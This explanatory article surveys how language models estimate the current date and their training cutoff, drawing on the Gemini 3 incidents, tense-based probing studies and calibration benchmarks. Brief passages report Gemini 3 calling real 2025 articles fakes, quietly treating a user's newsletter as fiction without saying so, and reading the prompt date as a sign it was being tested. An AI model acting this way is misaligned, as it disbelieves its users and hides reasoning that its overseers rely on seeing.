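On November 17, 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, and it rejected the claim. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) gives the dates, and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Karpathy's account. When he showed the model articles and pictures from 2025, it responded that they were fakes and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated.

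Karpathy later noticed he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date. He also suspected he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation. According to dig.watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), the model's pretraining data ended in 2024.

### A wrong date or a wrong inference

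Google had a similar problem six months earlier with AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) reported that the feature answered the question "Is it 2025?" with "No, it is not 2025." Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) noted that the answer gave the right day and month but the wrong year. No model can learn today's day and month from its training, so something in the system must have supplied them. That source may have left out the year, or the model may have overridden it.

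Google fixed the answer within days, though the old one still turned up occasionally. TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the new answer began "Yes, according to the provided information", which suggests that Google had put the year in the prompt.

In January 2026, several chatbots denied that 2027 was next year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with "No", correctly gave the date as January 15, 2026, said that next year would therefore be 2027, and then corrected itself (Landymore, 2026, *Google’s AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*). ChatGPT 5.2 made and corrected the same mistake. Neither model was wrong about the date. A model that answers immediately has to choose "Yes" or "No" before writing out any reasoning, so it can start with the wrong word and correct it a sentence later.

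The two kinds of mistake can also occur together. AI Overviews gave the current year as 2026 but described 2027 as two years away, and concluded that next year was 2028. 2027 is two years after 2025, so the feature may have combined the year in its prompt with a calculation that assumed it was 2025. On another attempt it gave the current year as 2025. Gemini 3, which had argued with Karpathy, answered the question correctly.

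A model can also doubt a correct date given in its prompt. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue, and the system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. According to the light summary of the model's reasoning that Google shows users, Gemini treated the newsletter as fiction set in an imagined 2025 and doubted that OpenAI's GPT-5 existed. It then returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

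*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes the same behaviour three months later. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it treated news reports from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality. In another conversation, it treated the date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. Its answers were nearly always reasonable, and the main problem was that it wasted a lot of reasoning. So a model can report one date while part of its reasoning relies on another.

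People post such conversations because they are funny, and nobody knows how common they are. The conversations also involve complete products, whose hidden prompts and search tools make it hard to tell what year the model itself takes it to be.

### Reading the year from verb tense

A team at Stanford University found a way to measure this without asking the model for the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past. The team repeated this for every year in a range and looked for the point at which the tense changes:

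associative year = the first year y for which P(was, were | "In y there") < P(is, are, will | "In y there")

Suppose that "In 2021 there" gives the past forms a total probability of 0.50 and the present and future forms 0.42, and that "In 2022 there" gives them 0.41 and 0.51. The associative year, or tense year for short, is then 2022. The present and future forms count together because English often uses the present for planned events, as in "In 2025 there is an election". The five past, present and future forms together took more than 90% of the probability, on average, in every model tested.

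Across 13 base models, the tense year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. An older method, which looks for the month whose Wikipedia text a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. The tense year matched the year of the cutoff in four models, fell before it in eight and after it in one. This evidence is a little weaker than it would be if all 13 models had different cutoffs, because five share a cutoff of September 2020 and another five share December 2023.

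Adding a month to the phrase reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but one model, OLMo2-7B, then gave the date as January 2029, five years after its data ended.

### The year a model gives when asked

The team's other measure was the declarative year, or stated year, which is the average answer to ten prompts such as "Today, the year is". Base models answer these prompts inconsistently and with low confidence. The base version of OLMo2-1B gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts and about 6% confidence in each answer. After fine-tuning on example conversations, the model answered 2023 every time, with an average confidence of 60%.

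To find out what fine-tuning had contributed, the team repeated it with altered data. They first removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, leaving 76% of the examples. The resulting model still gave a consistent year, but it was 2021. When they instead added 200 to every such number, the model gave 2223. Practice in answering questions therefore made the answers consistent, while the years in the examples largely determined which year the model gave. A developer who reuses conversations from two years ago could accidentally teach a new model that it is still that year.

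The stated year also seems to have no fixed place in the network. When the team switched off small parts of OLMo2-7B, the parts that affected the answer changed with the wording of the question. For the tense year, the parts that process the digits of the year mattered most.

### Changing one year without the other

Developers usually tell a chatbot the date in its system prompt. To test the effect, the team fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the prompt "The current year is 2023", then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the tense year matched in 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. When the prompt gave the year as 1988, for example, the stated year was 1988, but the model still preferred the past tense for every year up to 2021.

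Without that special fine-tuning, the same model stated the right year only 50.7% of the time, so it had partly learned to take the date from the prompt. The team also tested larger and newer models, which had received no extra training:

| Model | Stated year matches prompt | Tense year matches prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
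| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The team interprets these results as a failure of prompting, which is fair for most of the models. But a match requires the exact year, so a tense year of 1987 counts as a miss when the prompt gives 1988. Qwen3.5-27B still matched more than half of the targets across a range of 351 years. A fixed habit from pretraining could not produce that result, so this model must often adjust its grammar to the date in the prompt. The two largest Gemma models show that size alone doesn't explain the difference, and the team tested no models near the size of today's leading ones.

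Other methods separated the two years more sharply. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years moved the tense year only when the target was fairly close. It reached 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, but stayed at 2022 for a target of 2223. Directly editing the weights to change the tense year brought it within six years of all eight targets, but the model still stated 2022 or 2023. Editing them to change the stated year produced every target exactly but left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. If the network used a single stored year for both tasks, changing one should have changed the other.

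### Is verb tense evidence of a belief?

The tense year might reflect a belief about the present, or only which words usually follow which years. OLMo2's pretraining had two stages with different text, and the Stanford team counted how often each tense followed the phrase "In [year] there" in a sample from each. The counts alone gave a tense year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. The two OLMo2 models moved from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024. Word counts can therefore produce nearly the same results as the models without any belief about today's date.

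The network's internal processing also looks more like a lookup than a comparison between the year and the present. In OLMo2-7B, the team found a single direction in the activations, at the last token of the year, that controls the tense. When they copied the value along this direction from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the tense changed accordingly. Values copied from sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" also worked, with success rates above 90% in several early layers, even though 1945 isn't a date there. Apparently the early layers attach something like "past" to the number itself, much as a network might attach Paris to France.

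A model's belief about the current year should also affect sentences that don't mention a year. The team tried 29 prompts about events, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after OLMo2's data ended in 2023, but the models still preferred the past tense. This test is weaker than it looks, because models this small may not know when the games were due, and most sentences that begin with "During the" are about the past.

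The models' answers about recent events implied an earlier current year than their grammar did. Naming Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for example, implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. On 18 facts of this kind, each worded in three ways, the base OLMo2 models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Older hosts and prizewinners have had longer to accumulate mentions, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models take the year to be much earlier.

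However, the change of tense also appeared with six other sentence openings and a much wider set of verbs, so it isn't a quirk of the word "there". But when the team put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019", the probability of both the past and the present versions rose towards the cutoff and then dropped sharply. Because this happened in both tenses, it may mostly reflect how often the training text mentions each year.

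For small models, the tense year looks like a habit of phrasing that happens to mark where the training text ends. There would be more reason to call it a belief if the model's other answers depended on it. Researchers could test this by editing a model's tense year to 2041 and asking how old someone born in 1990 is, or whether an article from 2030 could be real. The Stanford experiments don't include such a test.

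### How a date in the question changes the answer

People can override the year a model assumes by putting a date in the question. The sentence "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" should end with Real Madrid, but with 2020 it should end with Juventus. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, tracked how four models with seven or eight billion weights process the year internally. They used dated questions that Dhingra's group had collected for the years 2010 to 2020, and kept the facts for which a model gave different, correct answers for at least two years.

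They first blocked parts of the network from reading the year. Blocking the person's name tokens made the right answer less likely, mostly when done in the early and middle layers. Blocking the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, had an effect from the middle layers onward. Blocking the word "played" had little effect. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one through the name and one directly to the last token.

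On the first route, the network's representation of Ronaldo moves closer to a representation of Ronaldo in 2010. Niwa and colleagues tested this by copying the activations at the end of the name from the run with one year into the run with the other. When they copied the 2010 activations into the 2020 run, the model's score for the 2010 answer rose and its score for the 2020 answer fell, while the scores for other years' answers stayed about the same. A general "2010" adjustment, estimated from other people and organisations, recovered at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change is specific to the person.

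On the second route, the last token reads the year, and later processing turns it into a preference for one answer. To isolate this route, the researchers took only what the last token reads from "2010" and added it to the run with 2020. They measured the result as follows:

R = (D_after − D_2020) / (D_2010 − D_2020)

D is the model's score for Real Madrid minus its score for Juventus. Suppose D is 4 in the 2010 run and −4 in the 2020 run, and the addition raises it from −4 to −0.4. That closes 3.6 points of the 8-point gap, so R = 3.6/8 = 0.45. The measured averages of R were between 0.37 and 0.49. In the example, the model would still answer Juventus because D remains below zero, so this route alone often isn't enough to change the answer.

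The two routes work in parallel. Their separate effects added up to within 5% of their joint effect in three of the models and within 7% in the fourth. The route through the name contributed 64–75% of the effect for questions about political offices but only 20–46% for questions about sports teams, and nobody yet knows why.

These findings come from questions that start with a year and that the models can already answer, so they explain how a model uses a date when it does so successfully. A deployed chatbot more often has the date in its system prompt and gets an undated question. The date still comes before the name, so the model could in principle use either route, but it first has to treat the question as being about today. Hossain's team showed that this step matters by adding "As of" and a date to the question, which was enough to recover the newer office-holder in most of their conflicts.

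### What a model without a clock should infer

With no date anywhere in the prompt, a model can still make a sensible guess. It will always answer questions after its training cutoff, usually by many months. If the developer releases it d months after the cutoff, and people use it evenly over the following L months, the average time since the cutoff is:

expected gap = d + L/2

If a model is released five months after its cutoff and used for a year, the expected gap between cutoff and conversation is 5 + 6 = 11 months. Individual conversations take place 5 to 17 months after the cutoff. If the release comes 16 months after the cutoff, the expected gap is 22 months and the range is 16 to 28.

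Both delays occur in practice. Claude Fable 5 has a January 2026 cutoff and was released five months later, in June. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a June 2026 cutoff for its current models, and its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026) gives their release months as September for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and October for Haiku 5.5.

GPT-6 Astra has a cutoff of April 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and was introduced on September 3, according to *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI*. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists cutoffs of May 18 and June 1, 2026, for the company's top model and its cheaper everyday model. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists November 17 as the release date of the latest pair, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The longest delay between cutoff and release is for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) lists with a cutoff of January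 2025 and a release date of May 19, 2026.

| Model | Cutoff | Release | Delay in months | Expected gap with a year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5½ | 11½ |
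| GPT-6.2 Astra | May 2026 | November 2026 | 6 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | January 2025 | May 2026 | 16 | 22 |

The assumption that use is spread evenly over a year is rougher than the delay figures, because some models stay in service much longer. OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, from November 2023, remained available until March 26, 2026, according to a user's comment on the *Deprecation notice* in the company's forum. Use spread evenly over those 28 months would add 14 months to the delay instead of six.

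But people move to newer models quickly, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived only 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If use of a model declines steadily to zero over a year, the average conversation comes 4 months after release, and the expected gap for a 5-month delay drops from 11 months to 9.

A model also can't learn its own release date from its training data, which ends before then. At best it can learn how long earlier models took to be released, and the table shows that this varies widely. It may misjudge where its data ends, too. In the Stanford study, the tense year fell about eight months before the cutoff on average, so a model starting from that year would need to add those months to the gap.

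Often even the year is uncertain. If Claude Fable 5 is used for a year, from June 9, 2026 to June 9, 2027, and its conversations are spread evenly, 56% of them take place in 2026 and 44% in 2027. The better guess is 2026, but a model that always stated it as fact would be wrong almost half the time. Giving the year of the cutoff can be much worse. Gemini 3.5 Flash came out in 2026, so if it gave its cutoff year, 2025, as the current year, it would be wrong in every conversation with the public.

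### When the prompt contains a date

A model should replace an estimate this rough as soon as it has better evidence, and a date in the prompt is usually far better. Suppose a model's data ends in December 2024, its prompt gives the date as November 2025, and, very pessimistically, half of all dates in prompts are false. Real dates fall within the model's period of use, so if that period is a year, a real date has a 1/12 chance of falling in any given month of it. If false dates can fall anywhere in a century, the chance for a false date is 1/1,200. A stated date within the period of use is therefore 100 times as likely to be real as false.

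Karpathy's test fell roughly within that period of use. It took place nearly 11 months after the end of 2024, almost exactly the gap expected from a five-month delay and a year of use. The model should have readily accepted the claim that it was 2025.

The odds depend on where false dates usually fall. If a developer trained a model on many invented scenarios set in the two years after its cutoff, a false date would have a 1/24 chance of falling in any given month of that period, and the odds would shrink from 100:1 to 2:1. This could partly explain what went wrong with Gemini 3. Blair suspects that Google trained the model on so many tests that it came to mistake real situations for tests, but nobody outside the company has been able to check.

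Documents are weaker evidence of the current date than a stated date, but a genuine article can't come from the future, so the latest one in a conversation sets the earliest possible date for that conversation. A press release from 2019 adds nothing for a model with later training data. An article from November 2025 rules out every earlier month unless it is fake, and Karpathy supplied several such articles. If the system prompt is out of date, as Karpathy thought his was, and a user shares reliable news from after the date it gives, the model should rely on the news for the date.

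If a model is given a date before its training cutoff, it should keep to its own later estimate for ordinary questions, because it has already learned from text written after that date. The computer's clock may be wrong, or the user may want a role-play. Whether the model can then set aside what it learned from later text is a separate question.

Giving a model access to the date solves most of the problem. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a discussion on Google's developer forum, one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in the Gemini app but kept giving the year as 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user explained that the app's models have search or other tools for looking up the date. A model with neither the date nor such a tool could still estimate the year. For Claude Fable 5, "probably 2026, possibly 2027" would be a reasonable answer.

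## Does a model know where its knowledge ends?

A model needs to know its training cutoff if it uses that date to work out today's date, and anyone deciding how far to trust its answers needs to know the cutoff too. But a model's knowledge usually becomes sparser before the cutoff. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a coach appointed two years before the cutoff may appear in a hundred weeks of match reports, while one appointed two weeks before the cutoff appears in only two weeks of reports. Web crawls also collect old pages along with new ones, and developers train models in stages, on text that may end at different dates.

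### Which version of Wikipedia a model knows best

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured the effect of old pages. They took about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted the first 512 tokens of each version, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

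N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, given the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. For each month, the team discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of scores and averaged the rest. They called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

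For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the month the Pile's makers copied Wikipedia. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the RedPajama model best predicted articles as they stood in mid-2019. The team searched this data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from general web crawls, which contained versions as old as 2016. The software used to remove duplicates had missed many that differed only in small details, so old versions of an article often appeared several times, while the 2023 version usually appeared once.

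The Pile includes the same copy of Wikipedia three times, which kept the effective cutoff clear. A Pythia model trained on a version of the Pile without those repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. RefinedWeb, another collection, excludes wikipedia.org, but a model trained on it still best predicted the versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other websites had copied them.

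*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* extended this method to five more models and found that it matched developers' cutoffs less well than verb tense did. But a mismatch with the developer's date is not necessarily an error, since the method estimates which version of a text dominated training, not the latest fact a model has learned. A model may be most familiar with the 2019 wording of an article and still be able to name who took office in 2022, because most of the words in an article have nothing to do with recent events.

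### Asking about the news

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested knowledge of events directly in *LLMLagBench*. They had a model draft about 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 whose answers would have been hard to predict. For example, a question might ask when Disney announced that Bob Iger was returning as chief executive. The models could reply that they didn't know. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct answer.

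The team arranged the scores by date and used an algorithm to find where the average changed. In its common form, the algorithm looks for the cuts that minimise:

cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + β × (number of cuts)

The penalty β stops the algorithm from cutting at every small fluctuation. Suppose four early questions each score 2 and four later ones each score 0. Without a cut, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it add up to 8. A cut in the middle reduces that sum to zero but adds β, so the algorithm makes the cut if β is less than 8.

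Some models' scores showed clearly where their knowledge ended. xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff xAI gives, and its scores then collapsed within weeks. When asked for its cutoff, it gave a date about a year too early. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got much worse after September 2023, ten months before the cutoff OpenAI gives, according to Pęzik and colleagues. When asked, it gave September 2021, which was the cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so it may have been repeating text about GPT-3.5 from its training data.

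Other models' scores declined in steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Anthropic's stated cutoff is January 2025. The team suggest that a model like this may have had its main training on text up to early 2023 and then been updated with a smaller amount of newer text.

That explanation may be wrong. Thirteen of the 35 models have a break between February 12 and 26, 2023, and they come from nine developers, who are unlikely to have all finished a training stage in the same two weeks. Perhaps many of the developers used the same web data, or the questions about later events are harder. Grok-4 has no break there, which may count against the harder-questions explanation, but a model with wider knowledge might also handle harder questions better.

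A model can also score lower because it declines to answer more often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the middle period, compared with 29% of those about the first, and it might have got some of the questions it declined right. To find out, researchers need to make a model answer every question.

### Predicting whether an answer will be right

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), an early study of whether models can judge their own knowledge, found that T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated when answering questions. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) got better results with larger models at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They introduced P(IK), or "probability that I know". This is a model's estimate of how likely it is to answer a question correctly, made before it proposes any answer.

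To train a model to make this estimate, the team had it answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal estimate was two thirds. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and distinguished questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. When the model was trained only on trivia and tested on other tasks, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for completing passages from stories, and the estimates were often much too low.

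P(IK) reflects knowledge in the prompt as well as in the weights. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame. The increase is sensible, but it means we can't tell from a high P(IK) whether the answer is in the weights.

A model could also do well just by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size that had trained on different text, using only questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only it could answer and 0.408 on those that only model B could. For model B, the figures were 0.477 and 0.409. The estimates therefore partly reflected what each particular model knew, but the averages differed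 by only about six percentage points.

More recent models do not reliably judge whether they can answer a question correctly when they are simply asked. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to answer each of 750 trivia questions correctly. GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.567 before answering and 0.606 afterwards, while Claude's was 0.656 before and 0.703 afterwards. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.864 from 2022, because Kadavath's team had trained their models for the task.

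Kale also asked 201 questions about local events that Marathi-language news outlets in India had reported before the models' cutoffs. The average gap between confidence before answering and accuracy was 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.38 for Claude, compared with 0.20 and 0.07 on the English trivia. Translating the trivia into Marathi made much less difference, so the language was probably not the main problem, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways. Models that misjudge their knowledge of thinly covered places may also misjudge their knowledge of the thinly covered months before their cutoff, but the experiment didn't test that.

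A model that knows more is not necessarily better at judging what it knows, either. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### The same facts, known and disclaimed

Unlike the studies above, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared the date at which a model's knowledge ends with the date at which it stops claiming to know things, using a benchmark called FinDendro. They were concerned about backtests, which test a forecasting method on past data, because a model that learned last year's share prices in training can appear to predict them.

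The benchmark has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. They cover monthly economic figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's decisions to raise, lower or keep its interest rate. A model first answers a plain multiple-choice question. For inflation in June 2023, for example, the options are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. In a separate prompt, each value appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value", so the model has to choose a value either way.

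Someone could get many of these questions right by repeating the previous month's figure. The team counted a numerical fact towards accuracy only if that strategy failed, which left 1,007 of them. For the 333 interest-rate decisions, they gave equal weight to rises, cuts and no change, because otherwise a model could score 78% by always answering "unchanged". Chance accuracy on these 1,340 controlled facts is:

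(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The table below gives the main results. Its last two columns give accuracy on the plain question, with the facts grouped by what the model claimed about them in the other prompt.

| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
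| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The accuracy column covers only the controlled facts, while the claims column covers all 2,226, so the two are not quite comparable. On the controlled facts alone, the paper's breakdown implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45%, which makes the gap between its accuracy and its claims about 31 points instead of 38. Two small Qwen models instead overestimated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting 36–37% right. All four models in the table came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

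### Where knowledge and claims end

Qian and colleagues set a threshold for each model halfway between chance and its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. A model that was right about 67% of those facts, for example, would have a threshold of 47%. They counted the model's knowledge as ending in the last quarter before its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, fell below the threshold. They counted its claimed knowledge as ending when the share of facts it claimed to know fell below half its level for 2015 to 2020.

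| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives | Developer's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | not published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge in the same quarter that its knowledge ended, but Llama kept claiming it for seven quarters after its accuracy had dropped to about chance. The length of this gap between knowledge ending and claims stopping depends on the threshold. With a lower threshold, Llama's gap stayed at six or seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

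Other tests put the end of Llama's knowledge much later. Pęzik and colleagues found that its scores on news questions fell in February 2023 and again that September. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models only a date and asked 20 times what had happened in the market, then looked for the last month in which they recalled an outcome more than 10% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, that month was December 2023, the cutoff its developer states for both this model and Llama 3.3.

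So Llama had clearly learned about events after mid-2021, even if it hadn't retained many exact monthly figures. It stopped claiming to know the figures in the same quarter that its score on the news questions first dropped. Perhaps it based these claims on how much it had learned about the period in general, which would be a reasonable but unreliable guide.

A change in the questions might also have contributed to Llama's early drop. From 2021 onward, FinDendro includes many more economic figures and share prices per month, but still only one interest-rate decision. Interest-rate decisions make up 38% of the controlled facts up to mid-2021 and 10% of the later ones. Llama got 32% of the economic figures right over the whole period, so a larger share of these figures would lower its accuracy even if its knowledge stayed the same.

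Like the other studies, Jia finds that a model's recall often ends before the cutoff date its developer gives. Of seven models with official cutoffs and measurable recall, five had recall that ended three to eight months before the official date, one had recall that ended on it, and one had recall that ended a month after it. GPT-5.5's recall, for instance, ended in June 2025, while its official cutoff is December 2025. Jia argues that these boundaries hold only for the task used to measure them, and Llama's results support that.

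### What "I do not know" might mean

Qian and colleagues conclude that the leading models know more than they say. For example, GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then chose the correct price, $55.51. This can look as if the model was hiding what it knew.

But the right price was among the options, and people who can't recall an answer can often recognise it in a list. Psychologists first measured the feeling of knowing with this kind of recognition test. GPT-5 may have been unable to produce the price but still able to recognise it as more familiar than the other three.

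How much knowledge a score of 61% implies depends on whether knowledge comes in degrees. Suppose that GPT-5 either knew a disclaimed fact completely or guessed blindly. If k is the share it knew, then:

k + (1 − k) × 0.27 = 0.61, so k ≈ 0.47

On that assumption, the model knew almost half of the facts it said it didn't know. But partial knowledge could also explain the 61%. A model that could always rule out two of the four values would get 50% right without fully knowing any of the facts, and slightly better partial knowledge would bring that to 61%. A person who expected to be wrong about two times in five could fairly say they didn't know and then offer a guess.

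The case for hidden knowledge is stronger for facts from before GPT-5's knowledge ended. It got 75% of these right after saying it didn't know them, compared with 33% of later facts, so it was using something it had learned about those years. But that could be partial knowledge. If it remembered the yen's exchange rate for January and March, it could make a good guess about February. The comparison with later facts doesn't rule this out, because the model wouldn't know the neighbouring months for those either.

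GPT-5 may also say "I know" only when it is nearly certain. We would then expect it to be right 95% of the time when it claims knowledge and to disclaim many answers that are probably correct. A simple test would be to ask for its confidence as a percentage instead. If GPT-5 gave about 60% for the facts it now disclaims, its "I do not know" would fairly describe partial knowledge. If it gave 27%, it would be underestimating or understating what it knew. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that probabilistic answers might give different results.

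The gap between what models get right and what they claim to know depends heavily on the type of fact, so a strict standard may not explain all of it. GPT-5 got 59% of share prices right but claimed to know only 5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 49% right but claimed to know only 2%. For interest-rate decisions, the two figures were much closer. The models may rarely be certain of a share price to the cent. They may also have learned from human writing that people don't usually know old share prices, and apply that to themselves.

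The claims are still informative, however. GPT-5 was right 34 percentage points more often when it claimed to know a fact than when it didn't. Comparing only facts from the same period cuts this difference by about half, to 18 points. The corresponding gap was 39 points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama and 8 for DeepSeek.

We can also express this as an AUROC. Before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 claimed to know about 60% of the controlled facts it got right and about 19% of those it got wrong. For a yes-or-no signal, that gives:

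AUROC = 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.19)/2 ≈ 0.70

GPT-5's claims, like people's feeling of knowing, are better than chance but far from perfect. That doesn't show that the two arise in the same way, because people have the feeling when they can't recall an answer, while GPT-5 chose its answer and its claim together.

### How claims can fall out of step with knowledge

Training a model on new facts may not update its judgement of what it knows to match. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained seven models on new factual questions and answers. Before and after this training, they asked each model whether it could answer each question correctly, and measured its judgement as the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

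Accuracy rose in all seven models, but the AUROC of their judgements fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to guessing. A further round of training on the judgements raised the AUROC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the gain in accuracy. So the model still had the information it needed for the judgements, but had to relearn how to use it.

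Fu and colleagues call it an illusion when a model wrongly says it can answer, and an omission when it wrongly says it can't. GPT-5's errors on FinDendro were mostly omissions, while Llama's included many illusions. Developers add both facts and habits of speech after the main stage of training, so a mismatch like the one in this experiment could produce either pattern. Nobody has tested whether it did so in these two models.

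### Telling a model to answer as of a past date

Researchers who run backtests often tell a model to pretend that it is an earlier date. FinDendro's last prompt combines a request for a prediction with instructions to assume that it is the last day of the month before the one in question and to "answer as you would on that date".

With this instruction, the share of facts that GPT-5 labelled as already known fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Llama's share fell from 63% to zero, and its accuracy stayed at 41%. DeepSeek's share rose from 37% to 46%. On facts from before its knowledge ended, GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers as predictions and got 82% of those right. On later facts, which it did have to predict, it was right 39% of the time.

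This isn't good evidence that GPT-5 conceals knowledge. Someone answering as they would have on May 31, 2023 should say they don't know June's inflation figure, so the model's words followed the instruction, but the values it chose still reflected what it had learned about June. To follow the instruction fully, it would have had to work out what it could have predicted in May without using that knowledge. Jia cites another study in which models told to ignore information from after a certain date still performed very differently from models that didn't know it.

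Mentioning a date can even bring in more hindsight. In Jia's main experiment, models received economic data for a month and proposed eight hypotheses about what would happen next. Jia calculated how much more often they were pessimistic in 11 crisis months, such as September 2008, than in three calm years. Any difference that appeared only when the prompt included the date would suggest that the models were using what they remembered about the period:

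date effect = gap with the date shown − gap with the date hidden

This effect was clearly positive in all six models from 2026. Jia then shifted the dates on the data by five and a half years, and the pessimism tended to follow the false dates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap between crisis and calm months was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia sorted the answers by the false dates than by the true ones. A model given data from a calm year but told it came from 2008 was therefore likely to expect trouble.

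The alternative is to use a model whose training text actually ends at the chosen date. Qian and colleagues tried 11 of these, including a version of DatedGPT, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models were too small to know many of the facts. Their accuracy was between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs, so their answers didn't show where their training data ended.

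## Can a model tell that a fact has gone out of date?

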